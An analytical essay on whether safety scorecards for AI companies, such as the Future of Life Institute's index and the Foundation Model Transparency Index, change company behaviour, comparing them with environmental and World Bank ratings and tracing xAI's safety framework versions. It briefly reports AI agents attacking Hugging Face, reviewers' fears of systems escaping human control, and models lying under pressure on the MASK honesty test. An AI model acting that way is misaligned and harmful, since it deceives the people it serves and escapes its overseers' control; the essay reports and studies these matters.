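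Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A company that dislikes its grade can therefore say that activists awarded it. The institute can answer that it publishes the companies' full survey replies, which anyone who distrusts the panel can check.

In his response to the first index, in December 2024, McDermid found the low scores unsurprising because the companies' frameworks concentrated on testing models after building them and included little about designing them to be safe. He wrote that it is still a research question whether safety engineers' design methods can work for such complex models. He also thought that one standard could not cover every use. For a general-purpose model that people use online, he considered it realistic only to test for broad harms and guard against them.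 When a model controls a machine that could kill someone, he wanted the layers of protection that engineers use in aviation, so that no single failure is fatal. His example was a drone that takes instructions from a language model but has separate, conventionally certified controls to keep it out of no-fly zones.

If McDermid is right, a low grade may reflect the state of the science more than a company's neglect, and embarrassment can't get a company to do what nobody knows how to do. SaferAI's later scores give a rough idea of how much of the shortfall this could explain. The median framework in 2025 lost 82 of the 100 available points. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have recovered 33 of them, so about two-fifths of the shortfall came from companies not doing what at least one rival already did. No company earned the other 49 points, and the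 scores don't show whether that was because the practices were too hard or because nobody tried.

### A scale that nobody passes

Kulp reported that few of the letter grades in the December 2025 index were above a C. Seven months later, the best overall grade was a C+ and three of the nine companies failed. A company could make expensive improvements and still appear in the same headline about an industry that falls short, which gives it little reason to make them. Leicht's *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* lists the "normalization of inaction" among the threats to tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities. Similarly, if nearly every company gets bad grades every six months and keeps releasing models, the public may come to see bad grades as normal.

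Numbers can also seem more exact than they are. When Stein-Perlman announced his rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman had already said he didn't "feel great about the numbers", but he thought they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

Graders have a good reason not to mark on a curve, which would give the most careful company an A even if it were still dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think that even the leaders' precautions would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control, so an A would mislead the public. Without a curve, a company's overall grade may hardly change as it improves, but separate marks for each domain or criterion help a little by showing its progress.

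### Companies that stop cooperating

A company that expects a bad grade whatever it does may decide not to help the grader. xAI answered three of the institute's surveys and then stopped, and three other companies have never replied. As companies disclose less to the graders, the grades increasingly measure secrecy. Cumming acknowledged in December 2025 that limited disclosure accounted for part of the gap between the leading companies and the rest. Graders reply that companies already lose marks for staying silent and that most of the companies in the latest edition took part.

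Some people in AI safety think that good relations with companies achieve more than grades do. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stein-Perlman posted a comment about the incident that year for an unnamed friend, who thought that the public learned as much as it did largely because some good people worked at OpenAI and because METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had stayed on good terms with the company. Alibaba, by contrast, had disclosed very little about an earlier and probably smaller incident. But another commenter complained that OpenAI had limited the outside investigators to one week of activity and seven set questions. Graders who work from public documents don't have to accept the limits that a company sets for groups relying on its goodwill.

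### Where the two views can be tested

The graders and their critics both think that competition is a powerful force, and most would like stronger laws. Their disagreement about grades comes down to four questions of fact.

The frameworks published just before the Paris summit don't show whether grades led any company to publish, since the deadline explains them equally well. The companies that missed the deadline and then got an F are more informative. If the graders are right that grades lead companies to publish, some of those companies should have done so soon afterwards, with no new law or summit to prompt them.

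Hermle and Leicht's argument implies that companies will revise their frameworks around dates set by law, and will loosen whatever is becoming expensive. Their argument would be weaker if a company had tightened a costly commitment after a grader criticised it, when no law required the change.

In Karnofsky's experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safety measure is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. Officials who think that way would copy the companies' own frameworks into law and have little use for a list of who failed. To show that the governments that hosted the summits used the grades, graders would need to identify at least one minister or regulator who acted on such a list.

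Hermle and Leicht thought that Meta had faced no consequences for having no framework. If companies that failed publicly have not lost money, staff or customers as a result, it is hard to see why others would fear a bad grade.

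## What ratings have changed where the effect was measured

Nobody seems to have compared graded AI companies with similar ungraded ones to test whether safety scorecards change what companies do. Most research on AI companies is more scoring. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, they surveyed earlier assessments and noted that these almost always find large differences between companies. But differences at one point in time can't show whether the scoring changed anyone's behaviour.

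Researchers have measured the effects of ratings on polluting companies and national governments, among others. One index of AI companies' openness has run long enough to follow the same companies across editions. These cases give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect and how to distinguish it from improvement that would have happened anyway.

The cleanest comparison in AI concerns face recognition. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe it as an inspiration for their own analysis. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later Raji and Buolamwini tested the same three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The first three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as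 the other three had shown in 2017. If face recognition had simply been getting fairer everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should have had smaller gaps too. The design is the right one for measuring a rating's effect, but two companies make a very small comparison group, and a measurable error rate is easier to fix than a weak safety policy.

When there is no comparison group, researchers can ask the people involved whether a rating had an effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study of a 2018 index that ranked 26 large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Nobody has published a similar study of the AI safety scorecards, though one would be the obvious way to check Tegmark's claim about discussions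 inside the companies.

### An index that sent companies a form

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a Stanford-led team of academics, grades companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models on which others build products. The questions cover topics from training data to how customers use the finished model. The index grades openness rather than safety and has no connection to the Seoul commitments, but its aim is close to that of the safety scorecards. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to encourage developers to share more information.

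For that edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had published. The average score was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54. In May 2024 they put the same 100 questions to fourteen developers, and the average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. OpenAI gained one point. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50, although the researchers scored it on the same model both times.

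In 2024 the researchers changed how they collected the information. They asked each company to fill in a report answering all 100 questions, then published the reports. A company could now earn a point by disclosing something for the first time in its report. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 questions. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44.

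Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the number of chips it used to train its model, how long it used them, and the resulting carbon emissions. Other disclosures were easy to make. Several companies gained points on data labour by explaining that they hadn't hired outside workers to produce training data, and OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it couldn't reliably detect text written by GPT-4. The average score for computing power rose from 17% to 51%, but the score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute that fall to legal risk, since the data may contain copyrighted or private material.

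Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the index probably contributed to the improvement, but acknowledged that it is "notoriously difficult" to say why companies change. Their comparison suggests that the form mattered more than the earlier grade. The six developers scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, within about a point of the eight that had been scored before. If a poor grade in 2023 had pushed those eight to open up, they should have scored well above the newcomers. The comparison is rough, however, because half of the newcomers released their models' weights, against three of the other eight, and developers that do so tend to score higher. The newcomers could also have read the 2023 questions and prepared, and five of the nineteen developers contacted never sent a report.

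Some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Companies whose users are mostly consumers may not have the same commercial reason to answer the AI Safety Index.

### Why the average fell

The third edition came out in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 40.69 for thirteen companies, down from 58 and not far above where it had started. Much of the fall came from changes to the index itself, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the index had stopped working.

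The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored as follows:

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

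The average score of the developers that stayed in the index fell from about 55 to 49, a third of the drop in the overall average. The rest of the drop came from changes in which developers were scored: five that had averaged about 63 left the index, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22, joined it.

The questions also got harder. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new. A company could previously earn a point for listing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

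The number of companies that sent reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, and the researchers searched for public information on the other six. The companies that sent reports scored about twice as high as those six, partly because open companies are more willing to fill in forms. To see how much this mattered, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six questions that anyone can answer without a company's help, such as whether the model's weights are public. Companies that had sent reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. The companies that sent reports were therefore more open to begin with, but the difference was much smaller than on the full index, where the form let them disclose more.

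Even so, some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 but later stopped. AI21 Labs stopped giving figures for the energy and emissions of training. Meta sent a report in both years but still lost almost half its score, partly because it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Wan and colleagues connect these changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. IBM and Writer became more open, and both sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

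The index still got companies to disclose information in 2025. When the researchers sent out provisional scores, companies clarified or corrected their answers to about 19 questions on average, and their scores rose by almost ten points before publication. Some of that rise came from fixing the graders' oversights. Wang and colleagues had found that eleven of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their models' weights from theft, a subject of those commitments. Wan and colleagues found that eight of their thirteen companies now disclosed this, and they attribute some of those disclosures to the index. The two lists of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

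Of the six companies with three scores in the table, the two lowest in 2023, Amazon and AI21 Labs, gained the most by 2025, and the two highest, Meta and OpenAI, lost the most. This pattern could appear even if no company reacted to its score. A low first score is often partly bad luck, such as a document that the researchers missed, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Low scores therefore tend to rise and high scores to fall, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Separating this from a real effect of low grades requires a comparison with companies that would have scored low but were not rated.

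### Polluters that got their first rating

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied American polluters' environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that scored companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. When KLD expanded the scope of its ratings, it rated some firms for the first time, though they had done nothing to attract a rating. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an outside event sorts firms into groups much as an experimenter would. An earlier version, Toffel's *Shamed and Able*, covered more than 650 firms.

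The researchers compared changes in the environmental performance of poorly rated firms with changes at other firms over the same period. Anything that affected all the firms, such as a new law or a recession, should show up in both groups and cancel out. The poorly rated firms improved more, and most of the difference came from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that could improve cheaply. A poor rating presumably worries a company more if a regulator might also notice it, and a company is more likely to act if it has easy fixes.

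Both conditions apply to AI companies to some extent. A company can raise its score by copying its rivals' frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues found, though this isn't always easy. Because of new laws in California and the EU, a grade published in 2026 might have more effect than one published in early 2025, although the laws themselves push companies in the same direction as the grades.

The ratings were only partly accurate. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that KLD's marks for environmental "concerns" summarised a firm's past record fairly well, and that firms with more of them went on to pollute slightly more. Its marks for environmental "strengths" did not predict pollution. This is compatible with the finding that poorly rated firms improved more, since a firm can cut pollution faster than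 its rivals and still pollute more than they do.

A good rating can discourage the behaviour it recognises. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research finding that firms gave less after a rating agency recognised them as generous donors. The researchers suspect that managers disliked the extra scrutiny, and that a reputation for generosity conflicted with the idea that a company exists to enrich its shareholders. Analysts and institutional investors penalised firms with favourable ratings, although slowly. The gap in giving between these firms and the others had been stable for many years before the ratings began, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation.

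If something similar happened in AI, the company at the top of a scorecard might relax, and the gap between the top and bottom companies would close without the bottom one improving. *Board reform versus profits*, a study of how companies adopt governance practices under pressure from ratings, develops a theory that companies give public ratings lower priority than established profit goals. That fits Hermle and Leicht's argument about what happens to safety frameworks when they become expensive.

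Unrated firms aren't a perfect comparison group. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* summarises research that found that firms with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. But the researchers argue that ratings can also work indirectly, by changing the competitive environment, and that a firm may respond more when more of its peers have ratings. If unrated firms respond to their peers' ratings too, comparing rated firms with them would understate the effect. The same would be true of AI companies if ungraded ones acted on their rivals' grades.

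### Countries that wanted a better rank

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index probably had more influence than any of these ratings. It ranked countries by how cheaply and quickly their regulations let people run a business. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studied how governments responded.

The Bank began publishing the index's data in 2002, added lists of the best and worst countries in 2005, and ranked every country from 2006. Doshi and colleagues looked at four measures of how hard it is to start a business in 134 countries and tested whether they improved faster once the full ranking existed. All four were better after 2006, but countries had already been deregulating. When the researchers allowed for that trend, only two measures still showed a break. The cost of starting a business was about 5% lower than the trend implied, and the number of procedures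 was about 2% lower. Both results were only marginally significant.

Doshi and colleagues call these effects modest and note that the ranking's slow introduction made any effect hard to detect. Unlike Chatterji and Toffel's study, theirs had no unranked comparison group, because the Bank ranked all the countries at once. Anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006 could therefore have produced the same break.

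Other evidence also supports the ranking's influence. Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials on the index. In half of the 26 countries involved, officials had publicly committed to a particular rank. More than 50 countries had set up or designated committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, those countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and climbed 11 places on average while the others dropped 13. Governments that already wanted to reform may have been more likely to form a committee, so the committees may not explain the whole difference.

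India is the most detailed example. Narendra Modi promised to raise the country from 130th to 50th in the Bank's index, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department issued 46 proposals that closely followed the index's components. India cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. Modi's government also ranked India's own states, and his finance minister used Bihar's low position to attack the state's leader before an election. India eventually climbed thirty places in one year. Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, but they think the index shaped which reforms he chose.

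Governments said they cared about the ranking because investors read it. To test whether a rank alone could sway investors, Doshi and colleagues described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also learned that the country ranked 30th for doing business, others that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the rank of 130 were about one point less likely to recommend investing than the control group. A rank of 30 made no significant difference. When the researchers adjusted for the investors' backgrounds, the effect of the rank of 130 shrank to about 0.6 points and became only marginally significant. They stress that the experiment measured what investors said about an invented case rather than where they put money.

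Much of this doesn't carry over to AI summits. Modi had a rank to defend, but no scorecard grades the governments that hosted the summits. A minister whose country's AI companies got an F might be embarrassed, but the grade is for the companies. The comparison works better for the companies if their investors or customers read the grades.

### Reforms aimed at the score

A government can raise its rank by changing only what the index measures. Countries with reform committees rose about one place for each reform, almost twice as much as other countries, which suggests that they picked reforms for their effect on the score. Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test, and they don't judge whether the reforms were good. They also cite a study that compared the Bank's index, which covered formal rules, with surveys of what firms experienced. The two differed widely, and some firms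 in poorly ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in better ranked ones.

Changes in the Bank's methods could also move a country's rank. In 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile. Chile's rank had dropped under a socialist president, recovered under her conservative successor and dropped again when she returned, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Almost nothing in Chile's laws or policies had changed. The center checked the official rankings by recalculating them with the same countries and method for every year from 2006 to 2018. Comparing editions of an AI scorecard requires the same precaution, because SaferAI has changed what it scores and the transparency index has replaced more than half of its questions.

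The World Bank suspended the ranking in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. It abandoned the ranking in September 2021, when an outside law firm reported that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's score. Governments cared enough about their ranks to lobby for better ones, which is a sign of the index's influence but also made its numbers unreliable. AI companies don't fund or govern the safety scorecards the way governments fund and govern the World Bank, so the same kind of pressure is less likely. But a grader that relies on companies to fill in its survey has some reason to keep them happy.

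### What to look for in the AI scorecards

If the AI grades work as these ratings did, companies with low grades should improve more than comparable companies that got high grades or no grade. Both comparisons are needed. Low-graded companies can gain on high-graded ones through regression to the mean or because the leaders have slackened, and they can look better than ungraded companies because graders tend to pick the strongest developers. Greater improvement in both comparisons would be fairly strong evidence that the grades work. The Seoul Commitment Tracker makes it difficult to compare graded with ungraded companies because it graded all sixteen original signatories at once, as the World Bank did with countries.

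Companies will probably also improve mostly where it is easy. A company might publish a policy it already has, fill a gap in its framework or answer a question it had ignored. Evidence from the other ratings gives little reason to expect a grade to make a company keep a commitment to pause if pausing would put it behind its competitors.

Ratings that are published regularly should have more effect than a single release. Governments set up permanent committees because they knew the Bank would rank them again, and Wan and colleagues report that some AI companies developed internal processes for the transparency index after its second edition. The AI Safety Index, which companies can expect every six months, should therefore have more effect than the one-off grades The Midas Project released after Paris.

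If grades affect companies, they will probably hurt those with bad grades and do little for those with good ones. Any harm depends on whether investors or customers notice the grades. An event study should therefore look mainly for losses among the lowest-graded companies.

The effects may also be too small to detect. Doshi and colleagues needed more than a thousand yearly observations of countries to detect changes of 2% to 5%, and even then the evidence was marginal. With only sixteen signatories, an effect of that size could not be distinguished from the ordinary differences between companies. Finding no apparent change from the AI grades can therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

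## Whether grades led companies to publish frameworks

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. The publication dates show which frameworks a grade could have prompted, but the companies that missed the Paris deadline provide a clearer test of whether grades led companies to publish.

### When each signatory published

According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the summit opened. Stelling and colleagues write that twelve companies published frameworks after the summit, but these three already had one.

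| Signatory | First framework | Earlier grade from SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | None |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | None |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | None |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | None |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | None |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | October and December 2024 |
| G42 | Early February 2025 | None |
| Microsoft | Early February 2025 | None |
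| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | None |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft), 20 August 2025 (finished) | October and December 2024 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | None |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | None |
| IBM | Only a summary of existing practices, by March 2025 | None |
| Samsung | Only a framework for AI on its devices, by March 2025 | None |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | October 2024 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None by June 2026 | December 2024 |
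| Inflection AI | None by December 2025 | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | None |
| 01.AI | None by December 2025 | None |
| MiniMax | None by December 2025 | None |

The last column leaves out AI Lab Watch, which drew little attention.

### The rush before Paris

No company published its first framework between October 2024 and January 2025, although SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both released grades during that time. Six of the original signatories then published theirs in February. METR's list of frameworks, begun on 8 February, included those of Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI alongside those of the three earliest publishers. The file name of Amazon's framework appears to record final edits on 7 and 9 February, and xAI dated its document 10 February, the day it was due.

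The Midas Project also put its tracker online on 10 February and announced the grades in a press release nine days later, so the tracker can't have prompted the frameworks that were already out. Cohere and Nvidia are possible exceptions because the exact dates of their documents are unclear, but Nvidia signed only on 7 February and the tracker did not grade it.

The earlier grades could in principle have had an effect. Four of the sixteen original signatories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Naver and OpenAI) had a framework before SaferAI released its first ratings. SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute graded four of the other twelve before the deadline. Of those four, Meta and xAI published something on time, and Mistral and Zhipu did not. Neither organization had graded the remaining eight. Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft published frameworks, while IBM, Inflection, Samsung and the Technology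 Innovation Institute did not publish full ones.

Half of the graded companies published frameworks, as did half of the ungraded ones. If the narrower documents from IBM and Samsung count, the ungraded companies' share rises to six out of eight. The comparison shows no sign that grades had an effect, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest one. A framework from Mistral alone would have raised the graded companies' rate from 50% to 75%.

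The promise Meta made in Seoul is a simpler explanation for its framework than the grades are. A framework can take months to write, so a poor rating in October could have led Meta or xAI to publish one in February. But Amazon and Microsoft finished in the same week without having received a grade from either group, and developers were already presenting their plans at the Berkeley conference in November. ConductAtlas' *Commitment Origin*, part of a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, records that Meta presents its framework as fulfilling the Seoul promise, though a company would probably rather credit its own promise than a critic.

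Companies may have expected somebody to count the frameworks at the deadline, and published partly to avoid being listed as having missed it. If so, outside scrutiny in general would deserve the credit, because no grader had yet released a scorecard on the Seoul promise. Comparing dates would not reveal this kind of influence.

SaferAI influenced one framework, G42's, by helping to write it, as its founder repeated in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk about European rules for AI. SaferAI had not graded G42.

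### Companies that missed the deadline

The Seoul text set no date after the Paris summit, so a framework published in the months following the summit would be some evidence that the grades led the company to publish.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the contents of the frameworks, lists the same twelve companies as having published one in both its March and December editions.

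METR lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents in response to the Seoul promise by March 2025, but neither seems to have released a full framework since. Counting them would bring the total number of publishers to fourteen, but it wouldn't support the claim that grades led companies to publish, because both documents came out within weeks of the deadline.

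The Future of Life Institute rechecked two of the six companies for its July 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had still not published a framework, sixteen months after the deadline. The institute does not grade the other four, and METR's December 2025 list is the latest check on them. One of them could have published a framework since then, but no report of this has appeared.

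The Midas Project gave six companies an F in February 2025. Six original signatories also have no full framework on METR's list, so these are probably the same companies: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. None of them had published a full framework by December.

None of the six companies published a framework before the end of the year, which makes a large effect of failing grades unlikely but is compatible with a small one. If a failing grade gave each company a 40% chance of publishing by then, and the companies decided independently, the chance that none would publish would be 0.6^6, or about 5%. With a 20% chance per company, it would be about 26%.

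This is also a difficult test for grades to pass. These companies had already ignored a promise to two governments and a deadline covered by the world's press, so they may have been the least likely to respond to anything. Several of them heard from a grader only once. SaferAI's later scoring could not put pressure on them either, because it covered only published frameworks. Inflection received no score because it had published nothing, while Cohere published a framework and came last.

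Lack of know-how is a weak excuse for not publishing a framework. METR offers to help companies write one and has published example drafts, including one for developers whose models are not among the most advanced. A small company could have adapted one of these drafts at little cost.

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) is the most awkward case for the graders because it has answered every Future of Life Institute survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) explains the failing grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, by noting that corporate self-governance is less prominent in China, which already regulates advanced AI and so has less need of it. This may explain why neither company wrote a framework unprompted, but Z.ai had signed a specific promise to publish one.

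The index also gives companies like Z.ai little reason to change. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks although it had none, and wrote that the rating largely reflected Chinese regulation. xAI, which had published a framework, got a D. Z.ai could reasonably conclude that publishing a weak framework would raise its grade by only a third of a letter.

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety framework. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026. If Mistral publishes a framework now, the law will be a more likely cause than the F it got eighteen months earlier.

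### xAI's draft

xAI is the only signatory that might count as a late publisher. METR included it among the twelve in March 2025 on the strength of a document labelled as a draft. If a draft does not count, then xAI missed the Paris deadline, received bad grades, and published a framework six months later. No other company's history looks as much like a success for the graders, and because xAI released five dated versions it is possible to follow what happened.

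xAI's (2025) draft, dated 10 February, was eight pages long and applied only to "future models not currently in development". xAI wrote that its plans for evaluating and limiting loss of control were not fully developed. The Seoul promise called for thresholds, but the draft's table of tests had "X%" in place of most of the limits, followed by examples such as scoring below 15% on a test of practical virology or lying less than 50% of the time on MASK. xAI said it would choose the real tests and thresholds for misuse later, and planned to release an updated version within three months.

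That made 10 May 2025 xAI's self-imposed deadline. In a press release on 19 February, The Midas Project named xAI among the companies that had failed to meet every part of the Seoul promise. xAI issued a new draft the next day.

Although the timing fits a quick response to a grade, xAI's changes don't look like one. xAI still called the text its first draft, and kept the placeholders and the three-month promise. It corrected the numbering of a section and widened an exception. The first version had allowed Grok, xAI's model, to answer dangerous requests from trusted users such as safety auditors. The new one also allowed answers to such requests when the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search. The revision did not address The Midas Project's complaint that companies' thresholds were vague.

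### The missed deadline

xAI did not publish an updated policy by 10 May. The Midas Project pointed this out publicly, and the news site TechCrunch credited the group in a 13 May article, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025).

Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, repeated the story the next day, 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quoted it, and All Global News' *XAI Safety Report Missing* (2025) rewrote it. All three repeated the original's mistake of placing xAI's draft at the Seoul summit in February. The Seoul summit was in May 2024, and xAI released the draft during the Paris summit, on the day its promise from Seoul fell due. Readers of these articles would not have learned that xAI was now late for the second time. It had first met a government deadline with a placeholder, then missed its own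 deadline for replacing it.

The four articles also count as only one piece of evidence about press interest, since they all trace back to TechCrunch's report, which was based on one watchdog's notice. The notice did lead to the coverage. Few people would have remembered a sentence on the first page of a February draft, and Wiggers presented the missed date as The Midas Project's finding.

xAI did not publish the policy in May or June. It released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, which drew wider criticism. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quoted an Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions.

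### The finished policy and its breach

xAI published the finished policy, its Risk Management Framework, on 20 August 2025. Gallagher calls it six months late, counting from the Paris summit. It was a little over three months past the date xAI had set for itself.

The new version was better in some ways. It no longer applied only to future models, and it contained two numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty on MASK must be below 50%. In its March edition, METR found no conditions for halting a model's release and no provisions for accountability in xAI's draft. In its December edition, METR found both in the finished policy, but it no longer counted xAI among the companies that specified when they would test their models.

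In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch called the removal of the draft's proposed limits on dangerous knowledge and skills the biggest difference between the two versions. It also noted that Grok 4's results in hacking tests were well above the draft's example limits. By dropping those limits, xAI avoided having to explain why a current model exceeded them.

The post also objected to using MASK as a safeguard against losing control of a model. In MASK, a model answers the same question twice, once when asked neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes to please its employer has lied, but this reveals little about whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. The 50% limit was also generous, because an evasive answer does not count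 as a lie. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%.

A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK, above the policy's limit. xAI pointed out that the model was a coding tool and argued that the risk was low because it was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas. The policy had no exception for weaker models or coding tools.

AI Lab Watch wrote about the breach. A few weeks later, Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, an article in the technology news site The Information that used company documents and AI Lab Watch's work. By then California's governor had just signed SB 53.

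xAI's next model to draw attention on this point was Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives its score as 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have worked to get below 50% after the criticism, or simply because the limit was in its policy, or the result may be chance. If the criticism did have an effect, the outcome was the smallest change that would satisfy the rule.

### The versions written for regulators

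xAI replaced the policy twice more. It dated the next version 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. On the first page, xAI states that the document complies with the California law. It adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths, where the August policy had focused on events with more than one hundred. Most of the rest is the August text, and xAI copied it so hastily that a footnote from the older document appears in the middle of a paragraph. The limits of one in two and one in twenty both survived.

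The following version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission could start enforcing its rules. xAI (2026) took its terminology from the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter it had signed, and organised the document around the code's four kinds of risk. The sections on analysing and accepting risk drop both of the old numerical limits. They refer to risk tiers and safety margins, and leave the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence. An outsider could compare two numbers to show that Grok Code Fast 1 broke the August policy, but showing a breach of this version would be much harder.

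The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, too early to consider the June version of xAI's policy, but it also missed the December version. Its July 2026 grading sheet for safety frameworks lists the August 2025 policy as xAI's latest. The reviewers therefore gave a D to a document that xAI had already replaced, and the institute can hardly have pushed xAI to write a version it had not noticed.

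### How much credit the watchdog deserves

The Midas Project's notice in May 2025 came before the finished policy. It named one company, one document and one date, as Vox had done with OpenAI's severance papers. Pressure this specific should work best.

But xAI took another fourteen weeks to publish. In that time, Grok 4 drew louder criticism than there had been in May, and two scorecards came out in July. The EU's rules began to apply on 2 August, eighteen days before xAI published, and xAI had agreed to follow a chapter of the code that calls for a framework. xAI had also said from the start that it would publish an updated version, so it might have done so without any prompting.

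The documents fit the legal explanation best. xAI names the California law in the December version and cites the EU's code in the June one. The introduction to the August policy mentions neither the missed deadline nor anyone who had complained about it. This isn't conclusive, since a company has good reason to tell regulators that it is complying and little reason to credit its critics. But the changes also don't address the critics' request for firmer and more complete thresholds. xAI went from example limits on about eight tests to two real limits, and then to none in the sections where they had been.

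The notice probably led to the press coverage in May. It may also have led xAI to publish the policy some weeks earlier, by making it embarrassing to let the promise lapse, but nothing in the record shows that it did. It probably did not determine whether xAI would ever publish a finished framework, because California law would have required one by the end of 2025 anyway.

### Evidence that would settle the question

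For xAI, the most useful evidence would be the date when its staff resumed work on the draft. The Midas Project would have a good claim to have prompted that work if it resumed in the days after TechCrunch's article, but not if it resumed in July, when xAI was deciding whether to sign the EU's code. Former employees would know, and the document's edit history would probably show it. Any correspondence between xAI and The Midas Project in May would also help, especially if the company gave a new date in reply.

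For the companies that got an F, one late framework could change the conclusion, depending on when it appeared. A framework from Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute would be more informative than one from Mistral, because neither seems to be under the same legal pressure to publish. If either company published within weeks of a new grade, with no summit or law approaching, the timing would be hard to explain except as a response to the grade.

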